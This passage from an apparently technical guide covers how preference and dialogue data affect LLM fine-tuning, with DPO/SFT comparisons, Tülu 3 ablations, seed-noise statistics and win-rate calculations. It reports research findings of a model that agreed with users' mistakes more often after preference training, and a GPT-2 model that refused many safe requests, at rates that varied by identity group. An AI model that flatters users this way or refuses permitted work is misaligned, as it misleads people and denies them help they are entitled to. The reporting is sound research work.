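Even the final replies are mostly poor examples. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read and labeled about 4,200 of the preferred conversations from the harmless half. They judged 11.8 percent acceptable because the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5 percent, the assistant was harmless only because it failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. In the other 43.7 percent, the preferred reply was harmful but was chosen because the alternative was worse. Only one person labeled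 each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but acceptable replies would still be a minority if their true share were several times higher.

The researchers then trained three older models with SFT on the preferred answers, followed by DPO. After training on the helpful half alone, GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing. After training on both halves, it refused 61 percent of the unsafe requests in the XSTest test, but also 34 percent of the safe ones. Some of these were probably not real refusals, because the software counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and the model had learned to apologize for not understanding.

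The refusals also depended on whom a request mentioned. On safe questions about discrimination, the same model refused 92 percent of those mentioning African Americans and 20 percent of those mentioning older people. Some identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the harmless half than in the helpful half. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms cut GPT-2's refusals of safe requests from 34 to 23 percent but made little difference for Pythia.

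### Using the preferred answers as demonstrations

Some developers used these dialogues directly for SFT. In May 2023 MosaicML, now part of Databricks, released MPT-7B-Instruct. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* says the team started with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests and answers, because its license allowed commercial use. They then quadrupled the data by adding a subset of Anthropic's dialogues, so about three-quarters of the examples came from a preference dataset. MosaicML's model card (2023) lists the same two sources.

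There is very little published evidence for this choice. The team gave one example and an anecdotal report that the model followed instructions effectively. They published no comparison with a model trained on Dolly alone, so nobody can tell from the release whether Anthropic's dialogues helped.

*Direct Preference Optimization* includes a more useful comparison. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small base model, on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's dialogues, then trained the resulting model further with DPO. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the preferred answers from held-out conversations. The DPO model won more than half of these comparisons at its best settings, while the model trained only on preferred answers did not. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model that imitated the preferred answers perfectly would only tie with them on average. But the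 DPO model had received more training, which could account for some of its lead.

Their experiment on summarizing forum posts avoids that problem, because SFT on the preferred summaries and DPO both started from the same model, which was already instruction-tuned for this task. More SFT did not significantly improve the model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. This is good evidence that the rejected answers contain useful information, although summarizing a post is a narrower task than holding a conversation.

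### Fourteen preference datasets on one model

Which preference pairs a model is trained on can matter as much as whether it is trained on pairs at all. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train copies of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT, with one copy for each of 14 versions of preference datasets. They tested every copy on the same 11 benchmarks. In the table, truthfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, and safety combines XSTest with a test of toxic language. Higher is better in all three score columns.

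| Preference data | Source of preferences | Pairs | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 44.2 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 45.6 | 62.2 | 90.4 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 44.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 43.4 | 54.7 | 91.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
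| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 44.5 | 56.1 | 90.7 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | People | 158,530 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 93.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 45.2 | 60.3 | 92.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 46.3 | 57.7 | 89.5 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 46.1 | 57.5 | 91.5 |
| Orca pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 90.5 |
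| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 47.8 | 68.2 | 93.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 51.1 | 67.6 | 92.1 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspects | Synthetic | 60,908 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 91.9 |

UltraFeedback did best overall. Its second version averages separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, which worked better than using a single overall rating of the same answers. Factual knowledge scores hardly changed, staying within a point of each other across all the datasets.

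Preference data can improve one behavior and worsen another. Training on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare anonymous chatbots, raised instruction following by more than six points with both the 2023 and 2024 data. However, safety fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic replies.

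Training on Anthropic's dialogues improved truthfulness by nine points and safety by 1.3, despite their noisy labels and poor answers. Some of the truthfulness gain depended on the amount of data. When the researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for a second experiment, the model trained on Anthropic's dialogues scored 60.0 for truthfulness, and the one trained on StackExchange scored 56.2, slightly below the starting model. The truthfulness gain from Nectar did not shrink.

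The truthfulness scores for UltraFeedback may also be inflated. The dataset originally included questions from TruthfulQA, and Lambert and colleagues removed them before using the dataset for Tülu 3. If the copy used here still contained those questions, the 69.3 is partly a result of training on test questions.

The second experiment compared DPO with PPO on five datasets. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher overall, with its largest gains in coding and safety, but scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. On Chatbot Arena's 2023 data, safety fell about half as much with PPO as with DPO.

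### Making pairs for a particular model

Since 2024, open recipes have relied less on collected preferences and more on pairs that developers generate. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had four models answer each request and used GPT-4o to rate every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring answers. When they applied this process to the requests in existing datasets, the new pairs trained better models than the original pairs did.

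Their ablations give several practical results:

- **More requests helped, but more pairs per request did not.** Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same requests left the average about the same.
- **New requests were slightly better than ones from SFT.** Even so, their best mixture combined the two.
- **The choice of judge made little difference.** Models trained on labels from five different LLM judges averaged between 56.6 and 57.3.
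- **Including the model's own answers helped.** Pairs in which one answer came from the Tülu 3 SFT model gave better results than pairs written entirely by other models.

Requests from real conversations had a small and inconsistent effect. Adding pairs based on WildChat requests that the model had already seen in SFT raised the average from 61.83 to 62.27. Adding unseen WildChat requests as well lowered it to 61.55. These differences are too small to justify a general rule about conversation logs.

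The training settings had a much larger effect. The team started from an early SFT model that averaged 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback with several algorithms. Ordinary DPO reached 55.2 and PPO at most 55.5, both slightly below the starting model. A variant of DPO that divides each answer's log ratio by its length in tokens scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A team that tried only one bad setting could easily have concluded that preference data makes the model worse.

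In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, DPO raised the overall average from 77.5 to 79.6. Most of the benefit was in open-ended replies, where the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 30.4 to 49.8 percent. Scores fell from 63.4 to 59.9 on competition mathematics and from 87.7 to 85.5 on safety.

Ranked pairs can improve a model even when the preferred answers are no better than its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on pairs of answers from two much smaller models, always preferring the 3-billion-parameter model's answer to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, without judging the individual answers. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, and TruthfulQA rose from 46.8 to 57.7. The idea is that the model can learn which direction to move in from the difference within each pair, even if both answers are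 mediocre.

Olmo 3's pairs of answers from a large and a small model are based on the same idea. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 of these pairs, from models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, plus 125,000 pairs labeled by a GPT judge and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Only the multi-turn pairs, about 4 percent of the total, are dialogue in the strict sense. The paper also found that the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users' mistakes more than twice as often after this stage of training.

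A DPO recipe that works for one model can fail on another. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) found that the model was less accurate on benchmarks after its first DPO run than after SFT. That run reused a set of Olmo 3's pairs, and the same recipe had not caused this problem in a conventional model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and two mechanisms spread the work evenly among those parts. The team suspected that these mechanisms were too strong for DPO's very low learning rate. When they switched both off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved the model's reasoning ability.

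### Choosing between the two routes

Training on demonstrations takes less compute because the preferred answers join an SFT run that the developer needs anyway. DPO adds another stage, which processes two answers for every request and compares both with the reference model. For Tülu 3, that stage took ten hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model. PPO takes even more compute. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one and scored slightly higher, although the team hadn't tuned PPO's reward model.

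Wrong labels and bad answers affect SFT and DPO differently. If both answers are sound and a crowdworker marks the slightly worse one as preferred, SFT still trains on a sound answer, but DPO also pushes the model away from the better one. DPO's weighting makes this worse, because a model that rightly favors the better answer is treated as having ranked the pair wrongly and gets a larger correction. If the label is right but both answers are bad, DPO can still learn from the contrast, while SFT teaches the model to write the less bad answer. The 63 percent agreement on Anthropic's dialogues is therefore mainly a problem for DPO, and the low quality of the preferred replies in the harmless half is mainly a problem for SFT. Ivison and colleagues still got better truthfulness and safety from those dialogues with DPO, so the label noise was evidently tolerable, at least for a model that had already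 had good instruction tuning.

It also matters who wrote the answers. SFT helps most when the answers are better than anything the model would write itself. DPO does not require such answers, but lowering the probability of an answer the model would almost never give changes little in practice. This may be why Tülu 3 benefited from pairs that included its own answers. The gains from the two small models' answers suggest that including the model's own answers is helpful but not necessary.

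A developer can also use both routes in sequence. When other models wrote the pairs and no suitable SFT model exists, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends running SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the full pairs. The SFT step helps the reference model assign reasonable probabilities to the preferred answers. This sequence makes sense only if those answers are worth imitating, so a developer should read a sample of them before starting.

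## Isolating the effect of the added data

An ablation trains the same base model with and without one ingredient, which is the comparison missing for MPT-7B-Instruct. To test dialogue data this way, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the base model, the chat template and the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.
2. Remove training examples that overlap with the test questions, then build two mixtures that differ only in the dialogue data.
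3. Train on each mixture several times, changing only the random seed.
4. Score every model on every measure with the same test settings, and compare the gap between the two mixtures with the spread among seeds.

The seed is the number that software uses to generate its random choices, including the order of the training examples. Two runs with different seeds produce slightly different models even if everything else is identical.

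Test settings can also change a model's score without retraining. Lambert and colleagues report an average of 60.1 for their 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model in one comparison and 60.6 in another. Only two of the twelve benchmark scores differ, presumably because the team ran those two tests differently.

### Adding one dataset or removing one

A developer can add dialogue to a small baseline or remove it from a full mixture. If v(M) is the score after training on mixture M, B is the baseline, F is the full mixture and D is the dialogue data, the two estimates are:

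effect of adding = v(B + D) − v(B)

effect of removing = v(F) − v(F − D)

Adding a dataset to a baseline and removing it from the full mixture can give different estimates of its effect, even without noise. Suppose a model trained on mathematics alone gets a chat score of 10. Adding conversations raises the score to 16 because the model learns to answer in full sentences, and adding safety examples instead does the same. With both, it scores 17. Adding conversations to the baseline therefore raises the score by 6 points, but removing them from the full mixture lowers it by only 1, because the model already learns most of the same habit from the safety examples.

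Similarly, several datasets may teach the same basic chat skills, which could explain a difference between two projects at the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added as many as 100,000 more from one category at a time. WildChat and OpenAssistant together raised the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 44.2 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 19.0 to 38.5, while one coding score fell from 35.4 to 28.7. Safety data alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 33.0, about 70 percent of the gain from the conversations. In *Tülu 3*, however, removing the safety data from the full mixture didn't change the AlpacaEval score. The projects used different base models and different kinds of answers, so this isn't a clean comparison.

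A dataset can also get credit for gains that come from the data it is combined with. *Dynamic Data Mixing Maximizes Instruction Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that models trained on ShareGPT alone were weak at mathematics and code, but did very well when mathematics or code data was added. Models trained only on the mathematics data had the best mathematics scores, so the specialist data probably accounted for most of the improvement.

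Adding a dataset is the more relevant test for someone building a first mixture, while removing it is better for deciding whether to keep it in an existing mixture. If the two tests give different results, the dataset's value depends on the rest of the mixture.

### The Tülu 3 ablation

Lambert and colleagues removed one group of data at a time from their full SFT mixture of 939,344 prompts and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on what remained. The "persona" data in the table consists of problems in mathematics, code and precise instruction following, each machine-generated using an invented character. Higher scores are better.

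| Benchmark | Full mixture | No WildChat | No safety data | No persona data | No mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 47.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
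| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 81.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
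| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 95.2 | 74.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

Removing WildChat lowered ten of the twelve scores. AlpacaEval 2 fell by 4.9 points, about two-fifths of its original value, which accounts for a third of the drop in the average. The safety score rose by 2.1 points. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18.4 points but changed no other score by as much as two points, so the team called safety data generally "orthogonal" to the rest of the mixture.

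The smaller size of the reduced mixture probably does not explain the drop in AlpacaEval 2. Removing the safety datasets took out more prompts than removing WildChat did (110,983 versus 100,000), but left the score unchanged. Removing the mathematics data, about a third of all the prompts, lowered it by only 0.4.

The TruthfulQA result is harder to interpret. Removing WildChat lowered the score by 1.6 points, but it should have raised it slightly, because scores fell as the team trained on larger samples of the mixture. Either the real conversations were helping truthfulness or the drop was due to chance.

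### How large a difference chance can produce

The team also trained the full mixture with several seeds. The five 8-billion-parameter models averaged 59.9, 60.1, 59.8, 59.8 and 59.8. The three 70-billion-parameter models averaged 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation:

s = √( Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1) )

The smaller models have a mean of 59.88 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. The larger ones have a mean of 71.47 and a standard deviation of about 1.3.

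An ablation compares two runs, and each run's score varies by chance. If the scores vary independently with the same standard deviation s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√2, which is 0.18 points for the smaller models and 1.9 for the larger ones. The 1.2-point drop after removing WildChat from a smaller model's training data is more than six standard deviations, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce it. At 70 billion parameters, the same drop would be less than one standard deviation and could easily occur by chance.

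Estimates of s from a few runs are rough. If scores follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the 95 percent range for s is about 0.08 to 0.37 for the smaller models and 0.7 to 8.4 for the larger ones. Even if s were 0.37 for the smaller models, the drop would be more than twice the standard deviation of the difference.

The baseline in the ablation table is also the best of the five seeds. Measured from their mean, the drop is about 1.0 points instead of 1.2. This hardly matters here, but at 70 billion parameters the best seed is 1.1 points above the mean. A researcher who compared that run with a single ablated run should expect a drop of about 1.1 points even if the removed data had no effect. An ablation should therefore compare averages, although choosing the best run makes sense when releasing a model.

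Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, built several versions of a Greek reasoning dataset and interpreted the differences in accuracy between them before checking for seed noise. When they retrained one 35-billion-parameter model twice more with new seeds, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been explaining, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

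They also give a formula for the number of seeds needed for each mixture. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ, using the conventional 5 percent threshold for a false alarm, a researcher needs about

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · s / Δ)²

For a 1.2-point difference between 70-billion-parameter Tülu models, with s at 1.33, the formula gives 26 runs per mixture. The final model took 50 hours on 64 processors, so 52 runs for two mixtures would need about 166,000 processor-hours. For the smaller models the formula gives less than one run, but estimating s requires at least two.

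Developers often can't do that many runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes an estimate that needs only one, made by comparing the scores of the last few saved versions of the model. This shows how much a score varies near the end of training, but may miss differences that a new seed introduces at the beginning. Averaging scores over those versions also reduces the effect of this variation on a comparison.

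### Noise on single benchmarks

The small spread at 8 billion parameters applies only to the average over twelve benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues don't report the spread for each benchmark, and some are probably much noisier, since ups and downs on different benchmarks partly cancel in an average.

Scores on some benchmarks vary much more with the random seed than scores on others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared older language tasks over five seeds. Its variances correspond to a standard deviation of 3.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and under 0.3 on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. No seed was consistently the best. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more across three seeds than MMLU scores did. Some biases nearly vanished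 in one run and were strong in another, but averaging over seeds recovered a stable pattern.

Safety scores can vary a lot too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small chat models on ordinary requests, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73 percent or 82 percent depending on the seed, though some of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers. Average compliance still rose after training in all four combinations, so the general finding is more reliable than the individual scores.

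For Tülu 3, the other ablations provide a rough substitute for the missing spreads. Removing WildChat lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points, while removing safety, persona or mathematics data changed it by at most 1.1 points. The 4.9-point fall is also large compared with the noise from testing alone. *Olmo 3* reports an average standard deviation of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on MMLU across 14 models tested three times each. BigBenchHard also stands out because it fell by 2.3 points without WildChat but rose slightly in the other three ablations.

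The 1.6-point fall in TruthfulQA is similar in size to the changes from removing other data, which were a 1.3-point fall without the safety data and a 2.1-point rise without the persona data. The 2.1-point rise in safety is somewhat more suggestive, because safety rose by less than a point without the persona or mathematics data, but two comparisons are too few to be conclusive. The ablation is therefore good evidence that WildChat improved open-ended replies, but weak evidence about its effect on truthfulness and safety.

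### Training length

Removing a dataset usually shortens training. The Tülu 3 runs made two passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, or about 14,700 model updates for the full mixture and 13,100 without WildChat. A model trained on more data could improve simply because it received more updates.

One solution is to shrink the enlarged mixture to its original size. *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (2025) did this to check whether its extra data helped because it was different or only because there was more of it. This limits the comparison in another way, because every original dataset loses some examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an extreme version, used in a training stage before instruction tuning, in which each test run drew half its data from the team's standard mixture and half from the new source. This makes harmful effects easier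 to notice, but a lower coding score could come from the new source or from halving the standard mixture's code data. Matching the number of trained tokens is also better than matching the number of examples, because conversations tend to have long replies.

A random sample is another useful control. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 examples that showed the most careful reasoning and another on the same number chosen at random. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0, so most of the first model's score evidently didn't depend on the selection. Their seed noise is large enough, though, that selection could still add a few points.

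Fraser and colleagues used a control to separate the effect of the original answers from the effect of further training itself. They kept the requests in their two datasets, replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written, and trained that model on the result. It was much less compliant with unsafe requests than the version trained on the original answers, so the content or style of those answers seems to have caused most of the loss of safety. A developer could apply the same control to a chat log by keeping the users' messages and replacing the assistant's replies with the model's own.

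### Answer length and format

Dialogue data often makes answers longer, and many judges favor longer answers, so a higher win rate may not mean better content. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the Tülu 3 table already include a statistical correction for length. Developers should still report the average answer length for both mixtures, since a correction may not remove the whole effect.

Format can affect even tests with a single right answer. All 12 Greek models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked seemed to have lost about 3 points in common sense after training. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The models still had the ability, but their long answers had kept the test from measuring it. Similarly, 41 percent of answers in the low-scoring seed run lacked the final line that the scoring software looked for,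 compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other two runs. Reading some of the wrong answers is worthwhile before concluding that dialogue data made a model less capable.

### Test questions in the training data

Leaked test questions in the dialogue data are especially damaging in an ablation because only one of the two models is trained on them. That model may then score higher because it has memorized the questions, and running more seeds won't reveal the problem.

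Lambert and colleagues checked for runs of eight tokens shared between test questions and the users' side of each training conversation. They left out the replies because developers often regenerate them. A token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to a shared run, and the question counts as leaked if more than half of its tokens match the same training example. For instance, a 40-token question that shares a 24-token passage with one training example is 60 percent matched, so it counts as leaked.

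The team treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2 percent of the questions in any benchmark. It discarded datasets that overlapped with the tests reserved for final evaluation. For tests used during development, it dropped the whole dataset if doing so barely reduced performance, and otherwise removed only the matching examples. It removed 11.3 percent of one mathematics dataset because of overlap with the MATH test. Average performance fell slightly over the rounds of cleaning, which could be because some earlier scores had depended on leaked questions or because the cleaning removed useful examples.

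Matching exact words misses paraphrased questions. The *Olmo 3* team tried comparing meanings instead, but couldn't reliably distinguish a paraphrase from another question on the same topic. Word matching also produces false matches, so the team ignored common phrases and, especially in mathematics, matches made up mostly of single symbols.

### When datasets help or hurt each other

Even a well-controlled ablation measures the effect of dialogue in only one mixture. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) tested how far such effects can be predicted. They used a language model to turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, causal explanations, questions that combine two pieces of evidence, and critiques of research methods. Each training run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen types, and excluded the type used to test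 the model. They did 751 runs with five sizes of Qwen3 model and one Mistral model. Some runs used a second set of texts, PubMed abstracts about cancer treatment.

They summarized the results with a simple equation:

accuracy on target T = μ + Σ β(S→T) · z(S)

Here z(S) is 1 if the mixture includes exercise type S and 0 if not, μ is a constant, and β(S→T) is the estimated effect of including S. Since the total number of examples is fixed, including one type means fewer examples of the others. The researchers usually report effects relative to an average type.

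The effect of one type of data on another often differed by direction. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on definitions raised accuracy on two-evidence questions by 5.3 points, while training on two-evidence questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Training on critiques lowered accuracy on two-evidence questions by almost 10 points. Selecting data by its similarity to the target can't account for these differences, because similarity is the same in both directions and doesn't distinguish help from harm.

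Before the test runs, the researchers recorded how much they expected to gain by dropping the types with negative estimated effects instead of using all seven. The table compares these predictions with the average results over three seeds, in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Target | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, neuroscience | Causal explanations | 2.64 | −0.90 |
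| Qwen, neuroscience | Two-evidence questions | 9.92 | 11.89 |
| Qwen, neuroscience | Critiques | 3.53 | 7.96 |
| Mistral, neuroscience | Causal explanations | 3.79 | 2.49 |
| Mistral, neuroscience | Two-evidence questions | 14.86 | 13.76 |
| Mistral, neuroscience | Critiques | 4.95 | 8.56 |
| Qwen, PubMed | Causal explanations | 1.18 | −0.95 |
| Qwen, PubMed | Two-evidence questions | 2.68 | 3.10 |

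The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. Both predictions that got the direction wrong were for causal explanations, and neither loss was clearly different from zero. The mixtures chosen with the 32-billion-parameter model also beat the all-types mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen models, so a team could do much of this testing on small models.

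The estimates carried over less well to other texts. On the neuroscience papers, the estimates for Qwen and Mistral had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, but their correlations with the PubMed estimates were only 0.55 and 0.28. PubMed also had far fewer training examples and test questions, so the change of subject may not be the reason. The selected mixtures scored better on the chosen target but averaged 2.4 points lower than the all-types mixture on the other tasks.

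In the equation, each type has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture. On the neuroscience papers, it explained about three-quarters of the variation in accuracy across mixtures it hadn't seen, for both models. Adding a term for every pair of types raised this to about 84 percent, so the types did interact, but their separate effects mattered more. None of the exercises was a conversation, and software scored the open-ended answers by their similarity to machine-written references, so the numbers don't carry over to chat data, though the method does. On the largest Qwen model, 24 runs, which took about 22 processor-hours, were enough to choose mixtures almost as well as the full set of runs.

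The estimates failed to predict the effect of training order. Siboni and Rostami trained on two types of exercise in separate blocks and expected better results when the more helpful type came last. Of the five pairs they tested, only definitions and critiques showed this effect, and it appeared at all three model sizes. At 4 billion parameters, putting the definitions last raised accuracy on two-evidence questions by 9.6 points with the same examples. Three other pairs showed no clear effect, and the fifth did clearly worse with the more helpful type last. A developer who plans to train on dialogue in a separate stage should therefore run the ablation in that order, because results from a shuffled mixture may not apply.

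## Measuring helpfulness

An ablation can show that dialogue data changed a model's answers, but researchers still need a way to judge whether the new answers are more helpful. A request for help with a letter to a landlord has no single correct answer, so researchers ask people or a language model to rate answers or choose between them, or they study how an assistant's users react. These methods sometimes rank the same models differently.

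### Ratings, choices and users' reactions

For their comparison of twelve datasets, Wang and colleagues asked 18 researchers and students to rate models' answers. The raters first marked whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it responded to the request, contained no significant errors and avoided repetition. They then compared two models' answers and marked one as clearly or slightly more helpful, or called a tie.

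An acceptability rating shows how often a model fails, but it treats a barely adequate answer and an excellent one alike. A comparison picks up smaller differences, but a bad answer can win if the other is worse. Both judgements also vary between people. When two people judged the same 119 examples, they agreed on acceptability 84 percent of the time. They agreed on comparisons 72 percent of the time, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie. A numerical scale, such as MT-bench's ten-point scale, distinguishes more levels of quality, but a 7 can mean different things to different judges.

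An LLM judge can rate or compare answers much more cheaply than human raters can. In AlpacaEval, a popular test, a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. The judge can miss errors and has biases, such as favoring long answers.

Users of a deployed assistant know what they wanted, while hired raters can only guess, but users rarely say whether they got it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction. In another 26.5 percent, users tried again with a correction or more detail, and in 4.8 percent they repeated the request without adding anything. Satisfied users have little reason to write again, so counting reactions probably makes an assistant look worse than it is. Users can also be wrong about whether an answer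 was correct.

### Calculating a win rate

Most comparisons are reported as a win rate, which usually counts a tie as half a win. For n requests:

W = (wins + ½ · ties) / n

The standard error estimates how much W would vary if researchers drew a different sample of similar requests:

SE = √( [ (wins + ¼ · ties) / n − W² ] / n )

Suppose a model trained with dialogue data wins 100 of 200 comparisons against a reference, ties 40 and loses 60. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (100 + 20) / 200 = 60 percent. The standard error is √((0.55 − 0.36) / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 66 percent. The model is probably better than the reference, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

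Results from different papers can look more different than they are because the papers count ties differently. For example, if a model wins 100 comparisons against a reference, loses 60 and ties 40, its win rate is 62.5 percent when ties are dropped. But it is at least as good as the reference in 70 percent of all comparisons.

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper that used AlpacaEval, notes that its software library provides a standard error with each win rate. The standard error doesn't account for differences between training seeds or consistent bias in the judge. Researchers comparing two mixtures on the same requests should calculate the difference in score for each request and estimate uncertainty from the spread of those differences. This is usually more precise, because a request that is hard for one model tends to be hard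 for the other.

### Twelve datasets and two mixtures

Wang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of LLaMA-2, separately on each of their twelve datasets and on two mixtures. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 805 requests with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They also ran five benchmarks with definite answers: MMLU (exam questions), GSM (school mathematics), BBH (reasoning problems), Codex-Eval (programming problems) and TydiQA (questions about a given passage, in 11 languages).

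The numbers below come from the main comparison table in the June 2023 version of the paper. The models are listed from highest to lowest win rate. Higher is better in every column, and the average includes the win rate.

| Training data | Win rate (%) | MMLU | TydiQA | GSM | BBH | Codex-Eval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 69.1 | 49.2 | 30.1 | 16.0 | 40.1 | 31.6 | 39.3 |
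| GPT4-Alpaca | 63.6 | 47.0 | 24.4 | 14.0 | 38.3 | 32.5 | 36.6 |
| Human + GPT mixture | 57.2 | 49.2 | 46.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 35.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenAssistant | 55.2 | 43.1 | 38.3 | 16.0 | 38.5 | 31.8 | 37.1 |
| Human mixture | 38.5 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 23.7 | 39.7 |
| Baize | 33.9 | 43.5 | 33.9 | 8.5 | 36.7 | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Alpaca | 33.2 | 45.1 | 32.8 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 27.6 | 30.2 |
| CodeAlpaca | 21.3 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 12.0 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 31.4 |
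| Dolly | 18.3 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 10.8 | 46.2 | 39.3 | 7.5 | 32.8 | 24.8 | 26.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 7.3 | 30.3 | 40.4 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 13.4 | 21.7 |
| FLAN V2 | 5.3 | 50.7 | 47.5 | 21.0 | 39.2 | 16.2 | 30.0 |
| SuperNI | 5.0 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 21.0 |
| CoT | 4.7 | 44.5 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 39.0 | 23.3 | 33.9 |
| None (base model) | – | 42.5 | 47.4 | 14.0 | 36.9 | 26.6 | – |

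The model trained on ShareGPT won 69.1 percent of its comparisons, and the one trained on FLAN V2 won only 5.3 percent. An appendix table in the same version of the paper gives 68.9 and 5.5 percent. A later version, which switched to AlpacaEval and allowed longer answers, gives 70.5 and 3.2 percent. These differences are small compared with the gap of more than 60 points between the two models.

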